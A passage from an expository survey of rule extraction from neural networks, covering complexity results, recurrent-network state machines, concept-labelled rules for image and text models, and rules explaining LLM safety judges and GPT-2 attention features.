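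Those inequalities are hard to read. The sheepdog network has four inputs, four outputs, and 79 weights and biases. Its 282 rules have nine inequalities each, with up to four weights and a threshold per inequality, so the full rule set contains up to 12,690 numbers. The conversion makes the network's logic explicit, but it replaces a short description that is hard to follow with a long one that uses the same kind of arithmetic.

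### What happens when the rules are cut

Plain rules without weighted sums are easier to read one at a time, but exact sets of them can be far longer. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, extract such rules from ReLU networks whose inputs are categories. Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units:

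$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(4\,\text{red} + \text{yellow} + \text{small} + 2\,\text{medium} + 2\,\text{big} - 5)$$

$$n_2 = \text{ReLU}(3\,\text{red} + 2\,\text{yellow} + 2\,\text{small} + 3\,\text{medium} + 3\,\text{big} - 5)$$

The network outputs "ripe" if $n_1 + n_2$ is at least 1. A red, medium tomato gives 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 for the first unit and 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 for the second, so it is classified as ripe. A red, big tomato is also classified as ripe. Every other tomato gives 0 for both units. The network therefore reduces to two rules, one for red, medium tomatoes and one for red, big ones.

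For larger networks, the program lists the feature values that switch each unit on or off, then merges the lists layer by layer. It puts the features in a fixed order in every rule to make merging fast. If colour comes first, a rule that depends only on size must appear twice, once for red and once for yellow. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this weakness, which means that some of the length of their rule sets comes from the method and not from the network.

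Lal and Mithal tested networks with six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. The full rule sets matched the networks on every possible input. They then made shorter versions by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case. The table shows the number of rules for a positive answer.

| Dataset | Full set, rules | Cut set, rules | Cut set, fidelity (%) | Cut set, fidelity on the network's errors (%) |
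|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| Contraceptive use | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5 | 53.1 |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5 | 53.8 |

The income network has only nine hidden units, but its exact description is about seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 distinct positive cases in the training data. It is longer because it also covers combinations of features that nobody in the data had.

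Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune these rule sets to make them easier to understand. For income this seems right if the aim is to describe typical cases, since removing 96 per cent of the rules lowered fidelity by less than a point. For nursery admissions, pruning removed only 38 of the 280 rules, yet the rest reproduced barely half of the network's errors. Pruning keeps the rules for combinations that appear in the training data, but the network is more likely to go wrong on other combinations, so anyone looking for faults would need the rules that were removed. Even after pruning, the income set has 553 rules, far more than any set tested in the user studies.

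Both conversions used networks with nine or ten hidden units. A network with 100 ReLU units has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns, or about 10³⁰. Many would be impossible, but a program would still have to find out which.

### The difficulty of finding and checking rules

Even when a short rule set exists, a program may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. The NP-hardness result that Zhou cites comes from Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996). A simple example shows why the problem is hard. If a network rejects every applicant, its shortest set of approval rules is empty, so a fast method for finding the shortest rule set would reveal whether a given network ever approves anyone. That question is as hard as satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem of whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true.

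Shrinking the network first does not avoid the difficulty. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimizing the number of hidden units in such networks is NP-hard, even with one input and one output.

Even checking rules that have already been extracted can be hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether given rules hold for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A yes/no question is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, one counterexample is enough to show that a rule fails. If the rule holds, there may be no short proof, and a program may have to rule out an enormous number of possible counterexamples. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast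 method for every problem in co-NP.

Wurm proves this by turning logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles come from a version of satisfiability with several clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". A solution makes at least one alternative true in every clause. The network uses a function that cuts values off at 0 and 1, which ReLU units can compute:

$$f(z) = \min(1, \max(0, z))$$

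Each variable in the puzzle becomes an input $x$ between 0 and 1 that feeds two hidden units. The unit $f(2x-1)$ stands for "true" and $f(1-2x)$ for "false", and they are never both above 0. Each clause becomes a unit that adds the outputs for its three alternatives and caps the total at 1. The network's output is the sum of the $q$ clause units minus $q - 1$, or 0 if that is negative, so it reaches 1 only if every clause unit does.

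The rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. For the clauses "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or C", setting A to 1 and the others to 0 gives an output of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the rule fails. Fractional inputs cannot make the rule fail when the puzzle has no solution, because a clause unit can reach 1 only if at least one of its alternatives has an output above 0, and rounding the inputs then makes that alternative true. A fast method for checking rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

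To complete the proof, Wurm shows that whenever a rule fails, short evidence can prove it, even though a counterexample could contain numbers with endless decimals. The evidence can be a list of which ReLU units are on and which of the rule's inequalities hold. Checking it then means solving a system of linear inequalities, which computers can do efficiently.

Wurm obtains the same result for M-of-N rules and for rules about monotonicity. It is also at least as hard to decide whether a set of ordinary rules is consistent, meaning that some ReLU network could obey all of them, or whether the set determines the output for every input.

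Another of Wurm's theorems concerns networks that output a number instead of a class. If each rule's "then" part only restricts the output, for example to a range, no finite set of such rules can single out one network function unless that function is constant. Wherever the output slopes, one can shift it slightly within a small region, using only values the network already produces nearby, and every rule still holds. The trees of Nguyen and colleagues avoid this limit because their "then" part is a formula in the inputs.

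Some questions about a decision remain hard to answer even after the rules have been extracted. Suppose an approved applicant answered "yes" to many questions, and we want to find the smallest set of those answers that would have been enough for approval if the rest had been "no". *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that finding such a set is NP-hard for networks and for decision lists, which are rules that a program tries in order. With a decision tree, a program can go through the branches, though there may be a great many of them.

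These worst-case results mean that every known method takes impractically long on some networks, but we cannot tell from them whether a particular loan network is one of those. Training is also hard in the worst case. Blum and Rivest proved that training a network with only two hidden threshold units is NP-complete, yet people train networks with billions of weights every day.

The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a network can be useful without the best possible weights, but proving that a rule almost holds does not establish that it holds. In practice, a checking program can succeed on many rules and stop without an answer on others, as Thrun's method does. Restricting the form of the network or the rules can also help. The counts of 252 and 512 rules are a different kind of limit, because even a fast method for every NP-hard problem would not reduce them.

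### When no finite machine fits the network

A recurrent network may have no faithful description of finite size. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a set of numbers, its state, after each symbol. Extraction methods usually divide the space of possible states into regions, treat each region as one state of a machine, and record which region follows which.

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), objects that this procedure can produce machines that exist only in the researcher's interpretation of the network. Two input histories belong in the same machine state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Histories that bring the network to two points in the same region of its state space may later lead to different outputs, however close the points are.

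Kolen shows why with a system whose state is a single number. At each step, the system doubles the number and keeps only the part after the decimal point. An observer writes A if the number is in the lowest third of the range from 0 to 1, B in the middle third and C in the highest. Starting from 0.30, the system produces 0.30, 0.60, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.60, and the observer writes ABABCB. Starting from 0.31, it produces 0.31, 0.62, 0.24, 0.48, 0.96 and 0.92, and the observer writes ABABCC. The gap doubles at every step, so halving the size of the regions delays the difference in output by only one step. Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three state units. A thousand states within 0.01 of a common centre began to give different outputs after seven steps, and after fifty they had spread over the full range the network could reach.

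Kolen's other argument concerns a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is in the right half or "l" if it is in the left. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. The patterns from all possible speeds make up a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because it would have to count without limit. A machine with a simple memory stack can recognise it, but not if the observer divides the circle into three regions. The kind of machine needed therefore depends on how the observer divides the circle.

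This example is weaker than it looks, because the unlimited counting comes from combining points of every speed. Kolen says that a single point produces at most three different patterns when there are two regions. Jacobsson mentions another possible flaw, that Kolen divides time into steps as well as dividing space, but still accepts the basic point that different ways of dividing a continuous space can give different machines. Kolen concedes that none of this may matter if an engineer uses the network only to obtain a machine and then discards the network. The objection applies to people who want to know what the network itself does.

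One reply is that a faithful machine does exist for some networks. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, gives a theory of how recurrent networks carry out the computations of finite machines. A network that does so despite small disturbances to its state has to keep the machine's states in separate regions of its state space, so a sufficiently fine division of that space will recover the machine. Casey also argued that noisy recurrent networks can perform only finite-machine computations, but reported in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* that the original proof of this claim was technically incorrect.

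Casey's theory does not include a way to check whether an unfamiliar network behaves like a finite machine. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, propose a test. Their program starts by dividing the network's state space into two regions, one for accepting a sequence and one for rejecting it. It splits a region whenever the same symbol takes different points in it to different regions. If the splitting stops, the regions are the states of a finite machine that matches the network exactly. On a computer the splitting always stops, because the program represents the space as a grid of points, so Blair and Pollack run it on both a coarse grid and a fine one. If the machine stays about the same size on the finer grid, the network probably behaves like a finite machine. If the machine grows sharply, the network probably does not.

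The networks had only 17 adjustable numbers and were trained on seven small sets of sequences. The last column gives the size of the smallest machine that fits the training data.

| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest machine for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, on learning the data | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
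| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, on learning the data | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

All seven networks learned to classify their training sequences correctly, but networks 2, 3 and 7 still failed the test after 10,000 rounds of training. For each of these three, a machine with three to five states would fit the data perfectly but misdescribe the network. Network 4 changed from one kind to the other in a single round of training, when its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004. Blair and Pollack point out that the test gives strong evidence but not proof.

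Jacobsson adds that real applications involve finite domains, so in theory a finite machine can always describe what the network does there. That answers the objection in principle, but the machine may be enormous. For network 6, which has 17 numbers, the finer grid gave 39,200 states.

### Networks whose weights are a formula

Another approach is to constrain the network during training so that its weights can be read directly as logic. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses units that cut their sums off at 0 and 1, like the function $f$ in Wurm's proof, and pushes every weight towards −1, 0 or 1. With suitable biases, each unit then computes an operation of Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be partly true:

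$$\text{NOT } x = 1 - x$$

$$x \text{ AND } y = \max(0,\, x + y - 1)$$

$$x \text{ OR } y = \min(1,\, x + y)$$

The loan rules fit this scheme. One unit computes $f(\text{job} - \text{default})$, which means "steady job AND NOT past default". Another computes $f(\text{home} - \text{default})$. A third adds the two results and caps the total at 1, which is equivalent to OR. The weights of this network are the rule set, so no fidelity is lost.

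Such networks are hard to train. Leandro compared three ways of forcing the weights to whole numbers on six small datasets, with ten runs of each. The first method updates all weights together using the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, and adds shortcut connections that make some units AND or OR by design. It produced whole-number weights in all ten runs on one dataset and in none on another. The second method, which rounds the weights every time the network computes an answer, always produced whole-number weights. The third, which penalises weights that are far from −1, 0 or 1, also always did, but on five of the six datasets its networks returned the same answer for every case.

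Average accuracies ranged from 47 to 71 per cent. On heart disease, the best average was 60.7 per cent. Since 37 of the 61 test patients were healthy, a program that called everyone healthy would have scored the same. Craven's extracted trees had averaged 83.2 per cent on a heart-disease task.

Leandro does present one heart-disease formula that scored 85 per cent and used only 5 of the 22 inputs. It came from the third method, whose ten runs in the main comparison all scored 60 per cent, so it must be from a separate run. The formula is short, but it uses an unusual AND that makes the conjunction of two half-true statements completely false. A doctor has to do the arithmetic to see what the formula implies for a patient with intermediate readings.

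In all the experiments on real and benchmark data, only one formula represented every unit of its network exactly. It came from an artificial task about robots, in which the network learned to answer "yes" unless the robot had a certain body shape or jacket colour, and was right 97.2 per cent of the time. The other whole-number networks contained units that are neither a plain AND nor a plain OR. The program splits such a unit into smaller ones and, if no split is exact, takes the closest approximation. The unit from the start of this section is one of these, so someone still has to find a formula for it even though its weights are whole numbers. Its ten weights of 1 and bias of −4 make it output 1 when at least five inputs are on, whereas AND would need a bias of −9 and OR a bias of 0.

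## Rules for networks that process images and text

The loan rules are easy to read partly because the bank had already named the inputs. "Steady job" means the same thing on every application, and the clinical tables that Kodavanti and colleagues used also have a heading for every column. Images and text have no such headings. An image reaches a network as a grid of brightness values, and a language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose that an extraction method found this rule for a network that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays:

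- IF pixel (112, 87) is brighter than 0.41 AND pixel (140, 203) is darker than 0.63 THEN fluid.

A radiologist would learn nothing from a rule about two pixels in a chest image, even if the rule matched the network on every test image. If the patient had stood slightly further to the left, those pixels would show different parts of the chest. A rule about coordinate 1,403 in the fourteenth layer of a language model would be even harder to use, because nobody can see that coordinate by reading the text.

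### Naming the features first

Researchers deal with this by writing the rules in terms of named features instead of the raw input. They look for internal features, which are quantities inside the network that are high for some inputs and low for others, and set a threshold above which each counts as on. They then label each feature, often by checking what the inputs that switch it on have in common. Alternatively, they start from concepts that experts have named and train a detector for each. Either way, the result is a table like the one for loans, with one row per input, one named yes/no column per feature, and the network's answer in the last column. An ordinary tree learner can then extract rules from this table.

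Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, applied this idea to a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It sorted posts from Twitter into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each hidden unit and each emotion, their program looks for the threshold $t$ with the highest purity:

$$\text{purity}(t) = P(z \geq t \mid \text{this emotion}) + P(z < t \mid \text{other emotions})$$

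Here $z$ is the unit's output. If a unit reaches its threshold for 90 per cent of joyful posts and 20 per cent of the others, its purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Perfect separation gives 2, and a useless unit gives about 1. The program keeps the purest units and learns rules over them. To label a unit, it masks a keyword in a post and checks whether the unit switches off. This requires a list of suitable keywords in advance. Geng and colleagues concede that labelling features for other tasks and models remains a challenge.

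### A wrong label on top of a wrong rule

Suppose that a classifier removes abusive posts, and that the rule "IF feature 7 is on THEN remove" matches it on 94 per cent of them. Somebody labels feature 7 "insult", and this label is right for 85 per cent of posts, meaning that the feature is on when the post contains an insult and off when it does not. A moderator who reads "IF the post contains an insult THEN remove" will predict the classifier correctly when the rule and the label are both right, or when their errors cancel out. If the errors are unrelated, this happens in

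$$0.94 \times 0.85 + 0.06 \times 0.15 = 0.808$$

or about 81 per cent of cases. The figure is 79 per cent if the two errors never fall on the same post, and 91 per cent if every error of the rule coincides with an error of the label. The fidelity score is 94 per cent in all three cases, because the program that calculates it uses feature 7 itself and ignores the word. It would still be 94 per cent if the label were "weather".

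The more antecedents a rule has, the more likely it is that at least one of their labels is wrong. If a rule has four antecedents and each label is independently right 85 per cent of the time, all four are right in only 52 per cent of cases, although a wrong label does not always change the outcome.

In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error separately. In their system, FLUENT, experts supply both the concepts and the rules. For example, a bee is a green metallic sweat bee if it has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on those legs. FLUENT detects the concepts in an image and picks the rule that best fits both them and the classifier's answer, allowing for how often each is wrong. With two of the image networks they tried, the classifier was right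 more than 94 per cent of the time. But FLUENT chose the right rule for 93.7 per cent of images with one network and 54.0 per cent with the other, because the concept detectors were right 93.3 per cent of the time with the first and 56.9 per cent with the second.

Because people choose its labels, FLUENT avoids badly chosen ones, but it does not extract rules from the network. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process. The rule gives an entomologist's reason for the answer, which may differ from how the network reached it.

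### Kernels in a chest X-ray network

Many image networks contain kernels, small filters that the network slides across a picture to map where some pattern occurs. In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on 400 chest X-rays to tell pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from healthy cases, then extracted rules from it. The researchers counted each of the 512 kernels in the network's last filtering layer as on if its total activity for an image was above its average for the training images, then grew a decision tree from the on/off values.

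A second network, used to label the kernels, located nine anatomical regions in each X-ray. A kernel was named after a region if the two overlapped closely in at least 70 per cent of the images.

The first tree used five kernels and had a fidelity of 98.2 per cent. One of the five had no label, and two were labelled "right clavicle" (the collarbone), although the fluid usually collects in the lower part of the chest. An experienced medical professional found no meaningful link between these three and the diagnosis. The researchers replaced them with kernels for the areas where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs, and fidelity fell only to 97.0 per cent. Replacing one heart-outline kernel with another gave a fidelity of 96.8 per cent.

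Three trees that give different reasons therefore match the network almost equally well, so fidelity cannot be used to tell which reasons the network actually uses. The medical review favoured the tree that agreed with medical knowledge. But Ngan and colleagues mention that the collarbone may show how the patient was positioned. If the network had learned to use position as a shortcut, the first tree would contain a clue to this and the edited tree would not.

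The labels are also less informative than they look, because they give a location without saying what the kernel measures there. One rule for effusion amounts to "NOT upper mediastinum AND NOT left hilar". Every patient has both regions, and the rule means that two kernels are less active than average, which the researchers link to a more uniform texture there.

Only 19 per cent of the kernels received a label. The network was 96.2 per cent accurate when intact, 94.3 per cent with only the labelled kernels switched on, and 93.0 per cent with only the unlabelled ones. The unlabelled kernels evidently carry much of the same information as the labelled ones, but the edited rules do not account for them.

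Similar methods exist for everyday pictures. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which names kernels by their overlap with familiar objects and produces rules such as "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink". A related system, NeSyViT, extends the method to transformers that process images.

### Words read from inside a text classifier

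*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's own vocabulary to name its internal features. The program translates the numbers in the model's middle layers into a ranking of words. A feature such as "bad" is on if that word ranks near the top anywhere in the message. The program selects the features that best separate the classifier's answers and combines them into either a logical rule with at most five conditions or a scorecard that adds up 16 weights.

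Gao and colleagues tested this on language models fine-tuned for narrow sorting tasks. On six two-way tasks, a rule with a single feature matched the classifier on 76.7 per cent of texts on average, and a scorecard with 16 features matched it on 88.8 per cent. The 16-feature scorecards' fidelity ranged from 98.3 per cent for spam messages to 75.0 per cent for sarcasm. On a hate-speech task with three possible answers, fidelity was 66.0 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for always giving the most common answer. The classifier was wrong on 281 texts in the two-way tasks, and the rules gave the same wrong answer on 66.2 per cent of them.

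The word used to label a feature appeared in the text in only 9.8 per cent of activations, so "bad" can be on when the text does not contain the word "bad". In a message complaining that a film was "soooo bad", the feature labelled "amazing" was on at "soooo", perhaps because it stands for strong emphasis. When Gao and colleagues refitted the rules using only activations in which the word did appear, average fidelity dropped to 63.3 per cent. Most of the rules' fidelity therefore comes from activations that the labels do not literally describe.

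These features matter to the classifier. Deleting the words where the most influential feature was active moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction more often than deleting random words, by 12 percentage points on average. In one toxic message, the feature labeled "hate" was active on "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words reversed the classification. The deletions often switched off other features too, so this evidence supports the rule more than it supports any single feature's label.

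Fidelity is a poor guide to the quality of labels. On four of the tasks, a simpler way of reading words from the layers gave slightly higher fidelity than the more complex method, 90.8 per cent against 89.9. But only 24 of its 64 selected labels were complete English words, compared with 63 of 64 for the more complex method. Its other 40 labels were fragments or words in other scripts.

Gao and colleagues also trained a small separate model to predict the 16 features from the text alone, so that the rules could run without the classifier. When they trained it to match the classifier's verdicts as well as the features, the rules agreed with the classifier more often (fidelity rose from 91.1 to 93.3 per cent), but their reasons matched the classifier's less often because the model predicted the features less accurately. It got all 16 right on only 17 per cent of texts.

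### Rules for a model that judges text

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other text, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extract rules for such judges without looking inside them.

The method starts by explaining individual decisions. A second language model, the generator, proposes concepts that support each possible verdict. A program called LIME then varies the words of the request to find which ones affect the judge's answer. Another language-model prompt, the verifier, discards any concept these words do not support. One judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The method's explanation was "harmful" because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite "culinary context"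 and "genuine inquiry".

The next stage, called GloVE, merges thousands of such fragments into general rules:

1. The program groups similar concepts that support the same verdict.
2. A language model proposes several common labels for the group.
3. A fact-checking program picks the label that the largest number of the concepts imply.
4. The label replaces those concepts and inherits their links to opposing concepts, and the process repeats.

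A finished rule might be "harmful IF violent request DESPITE fictional setting, cooking". It applies only if the text contains a violent request and also a fictional setting, cooking, or both. A reader could easily take "despite" to mean that the fictional setting and cooking make no difference, and so expect the rule to cover a violent request with neither.

Unlike the labels on kernels, GloVE's labels are part of the rule, because applying the rule means deciding whether the text contains the labelled concept. A bad label can therefore lower fidelity. When Gajcin and colleagues left out the fact-checking step for one judge, fidelity on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of harmful requests, fell from 99 per cent to zero.

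The table gives fidelity for two judges, with 5 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). GELPE is an earlier method that builds a decision tree from important words.

| Test set | Granite Guardian, GloVE / GELPE (%) | Llama Guard, GloVE / GELPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 / 61 | 93 / 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 / 71 | 73 / 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 / 34 | 97 / 99 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 83 / 71 | 57 / 68 |
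| SafeRLHF | 84 / 56 | 70 / 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 / 22 | 97 / 99 |
| XSTest | 74 / 52 | 60 / 63 |

Gajcin and colleagues call the rules highly faithful, which seems too generous. The best results come from AgentHarm, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist largely of harmful requests. If a judge flags nearly all of these, a single rule that labels everything harmful will also score well. XSTest is a better test because it includes safe requests that sound dangerous, and the rules matched Llama Guard on only 60 per cent of its requests.

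The moderation data are worse. In the comparison without fact-checking, Llama Guard and the rules extracted for it hardly ever both labelled a text harmful, yet the rules matched 73 per cent of its decisions. Llama Guard must therefore have labelled roughly three quarters or more of these texts harmless. A rule that labelled every text harmless would have beaten the full method, which scored 56 per cent in that comparison.

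Gajcin and colleagues also consider it a strength of GloVE that its rules withstand rewording of the texts. When they surrounded the moderation texts with unrelated material, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 4. As a description of the judge, the rules therefore omit one of its main weaknesses.

### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used rules to describe the parts of a language model instead of its final answers. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. At each word, an attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among that word and the earlier ones, and copies information from them in proportion to the attention each receives. To split a head's output into features, they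 used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a long list of numbers as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary.

A basic rule for networks that process text is the skip-gram, which links an earlier word to the current one. For example, one feature in the first layer is on when the current word is "then" and an earlier word is "If". Two numbers from the model's weights determine the rule's strength: the attention between the two words and how much the earlier word raises the feature.

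The same numbers can be used to find absence rules. Another feature is on at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". That pair has an attention score of 0.079, and "://" raises the feature by 0.119. But "twitter" has a higher attention score, 0.097, and lowers the feature by 0.007. Because attention is limited, "twitter" draws it away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who labelled the feature from examples that switch it on would write "web addresses" and miss this exception. Friedman and colleagues found possible absence rules for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that grows stronger when "games" appears several times.

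The dictionary of input features has 24,576 entries, which allows about 600 million pairs. The program narrows these to 10,000 candidates for each output feature and ranks them. About 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the sampled features well, though the results are worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since it compared texts that activate a feature most strongly with random texts that do not activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample contains few near misses, on which an overly broad rule would fail.

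GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers gave each a dictionary of 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, a full description could need about 29 million rules for attention alone, which is another form of the growth described in the previous section. The condition of an "If … then" rule can be written in words, but its conclusion is only that a certain numbered feature, which has no name, is on.

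### How much of a network the rules cover

| Work | Network | Task | What the rules match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngan and colleagues | VGG-16, an image network | Fluid or healthy, in frontal chest X-rays | 97 to 98% of decisions |
| Gao and colleagues | Six text classifiers, 0.8 to about 4 billion parameters | Four two-way sorting tasks | 77 to 95% of decisions |
| Gajcin and colleagues | Judges with 5 and 8 billion parameters | Harmful or harmless | 57 to 98% of decisions |
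| Friedman and colleagues | GPT-2 small | When attention features are on | Most sampled features, with about 100 rules each |

Fidelity is highest and most uniform for the narrowest task, in which the network only had to separate one condition from healthy lungs. The method treats the largest network, a judge with 8 billion parameters, as a black box. Each classifier or judge chooses from a short list of answers. GPT-2 small generates text, but its rules cover the attention layers and not the generated text, so how much of its overall behaviour they explain is unknown.

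### Labels chosen by another model

In GloVE, language models choose all the words, and none of them has access to the judge's internals. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that explanations based on observing a model from outside are superficial. They insert the pattern of numbers that represents a feature into a language model and train its later layers to describe the feature. When they reversed a pattern, the description changed correspondingly, and when they combined several patterns, the description combined their meanings. This shows that the descriptions depend on the feature itself, but not that a reader can tell from one when the feature will be on.

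Under Michie's ultra-strong criterion, it does not matter where a label comes from, as long as the labelled rules help people predict the network's answers. On this view, a label is a hypothesis about the network that needs testing. Geng's masking and Gao's deletions test labels in this way, although programs ran the tests without human readers.

A fluent label can appear verified when it is not. GloVE's verifier would accept the label "violent language" if the influential words included "murder" and "stabbing". The label would pass even if the judge reacted only to those two words, and a reader would wrongly expect the judge to flag threats phrased in other ways. Language models trained on similar text may also tend to describe a judge of harm as detecting violence, so agreement between the generator and the verifier is weak evidence about the judge.

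Researchers could test the labels by giving one group the real rules and another the same rules with the labels shuffled, then asking both to predict the network's answers. Gajcin and colleagues ran a simpler study. They showed 18 people at their organisation rules from either GloVE or GELPE and asked them to predict a judge's verdict on ten XSTest requests. Participants with GloVE's rules were right 60 per cent of the time and those with GELPE's rules 58 per cent; guessing would give about 50 per cent. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful but reportedly struggled to understand them. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large benefit, and it did not find one.

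## Uses for rule sets that people cannot read

Exact rule sets can run to thousands of rules even for small networks, and the short rules extracted from a model that judges whether requests are harmful did little to help people predict its verdicts. Contrary to the field's usual aim, Jacobsson, who wrote a 2006 thesis on rule extraction, concludes that if a system has no short description, an extraction method should not give up fidelity to produce one. He argues that the rule set should grow as large as it must, and that people should query it instead of reading it.

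### Models that answer questions

Scientists already use simulations that they cannot follow in full, because they only need to understand the question and the answer. Jacobsson's example is a simulation of the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which may have millions of variables, too many for any researcher to follow. A researcher can still use it to find out whether a certain magnetic field will keep the plasma stable, and can understand the answer that it will in 90 per cent of cases.

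In Jacobsson's other example, someone measures 1,000 earthworms and finds an average length of 15 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. An angler needs ten worms longer than 20 cm and can dig up ten worms a minute. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, about one worm in twenty is long enough, so the angler should expect to dig up 200 worms, which takes 20 minutes. Without the model, the angler would have to dig several times to get an estimate. The measuring is tedious, but afterwards answering any number of questions about length takes almost no effort.

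An extracted rule set could play the same role for a network. Extraction takes computing time once, and the rule set then serves as a "proxy for queries" between the questioner and the network. Jacobsson therefore wants researchers to judge rule sets by how easily people can query them, which the four standard measures leave out. Fidelity still matters, because an unfaithful rule set gives wrong answers.

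Neither example quite fits an unreadable rule set. The worm model consists of two numbers that anyone can understand, so it shows the value of a proxy but not of an unreadable one. The plasma simulation is unreadable, but the researcher queries it directly. Anyone can also query a trained network directly, so the plasma example is just as good a reason for leaving the network as it is. Jacobsson's argument also requires questions that are easier to answer with an extracted model than with the network.

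### How CrySSMEx builds a state machine

Jacobsson's extraction program, CrySSMEx (the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), produces models meant for this kind of use. It turns a recurrent network into a state machine by starting with a very crude machine and repeatedly refining its most uncertain parts. The program works from a recording of the running network, which contains each input, the output, and the values of the hidden units before and after the input.

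1. The first machine has a single state, which stands for every possible combination of hidden-unit values.
2. For each combination of state and input, the program measures how uncertain the output is, using the same formula that Trepan uses to choose its tests.
3. In each uncertain state, it takes the input with the highest value and sorts the recorded hidden-unit values by the output that followed. If the outputs are already certain, it sorts by the next state instead.
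4. It splits the state into regions that separate these groups.
5. It merges any states that no recorded sequence of later inputs can tell apart.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until every recorded combination of state and input leads to one output and one next state.

Jacobsson trained a network with two hidden units on a long string made of "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order. The network had to predict the next letter, which is possible for vowels but not for consonants. In the one-state machine, an "i" is followed half the time by a prediction of another "i" and half the time by no definite prediction, because a consonant comes next, so the uncertainty is 1. After a "u" the split is two to one, which gives 0.92, so the program deals with "i" first. The second round deals with "u" and merges two equivalent states. All the outputs are now certain, but in one state a "u" can still lead to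 either of two next states. A third round splits that state, and the program stops with three states.

A harder test used 100 networks that had learned to process strings of one to ten a's followed by the same number of b's. Jacobsson recorded each network on 200 strings of each length. CrySSMEx found an 11-state machine for every network, and each machine matched its network's outputs throughout the recording. An older method, which divides the space of hidden-unit values into a regular grid, typically needed at least 40 by 40 cells, and its machines had between 25 and 70 states.

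The program did less well with other recordings. When Jacobsson used only ten strings of each length, it sometimes merged states and split them again repeatedly. With strings longer than ten a's, some machines seemed to grow indefinitely. On a chaotic system, the number of states and the number of states per correctly predicted output both rose exponentially from round to round. Kolen's objection to extracting finite machines from such systems therefore still applies, although each round usually improved the predictions.

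Because CrySSMEx relies on a recording, its machines have gaps. In the three-syllable example, one state has no transition for the letter "g" because the network never received a "g" in that situation, so the machine contains no information about what would happen. Such gaps are useful because the network itself produces an output for any input, however strange. But the machine doesn't store how often each transition occurred, so one that occurred once looks as reliable as one that occurred a thousand times. Jacobsson suggests adding these counts and using the gaps to decide which inputs to try on the network next.

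### Questions that are hard to put to a network

The argument for using a rule set in place of the network is that it can help answer questions about all inputs, such as whether any sequence can ever produce a certain output. For a particular input, it is better to run the network itself, because a rule set can only add errors.

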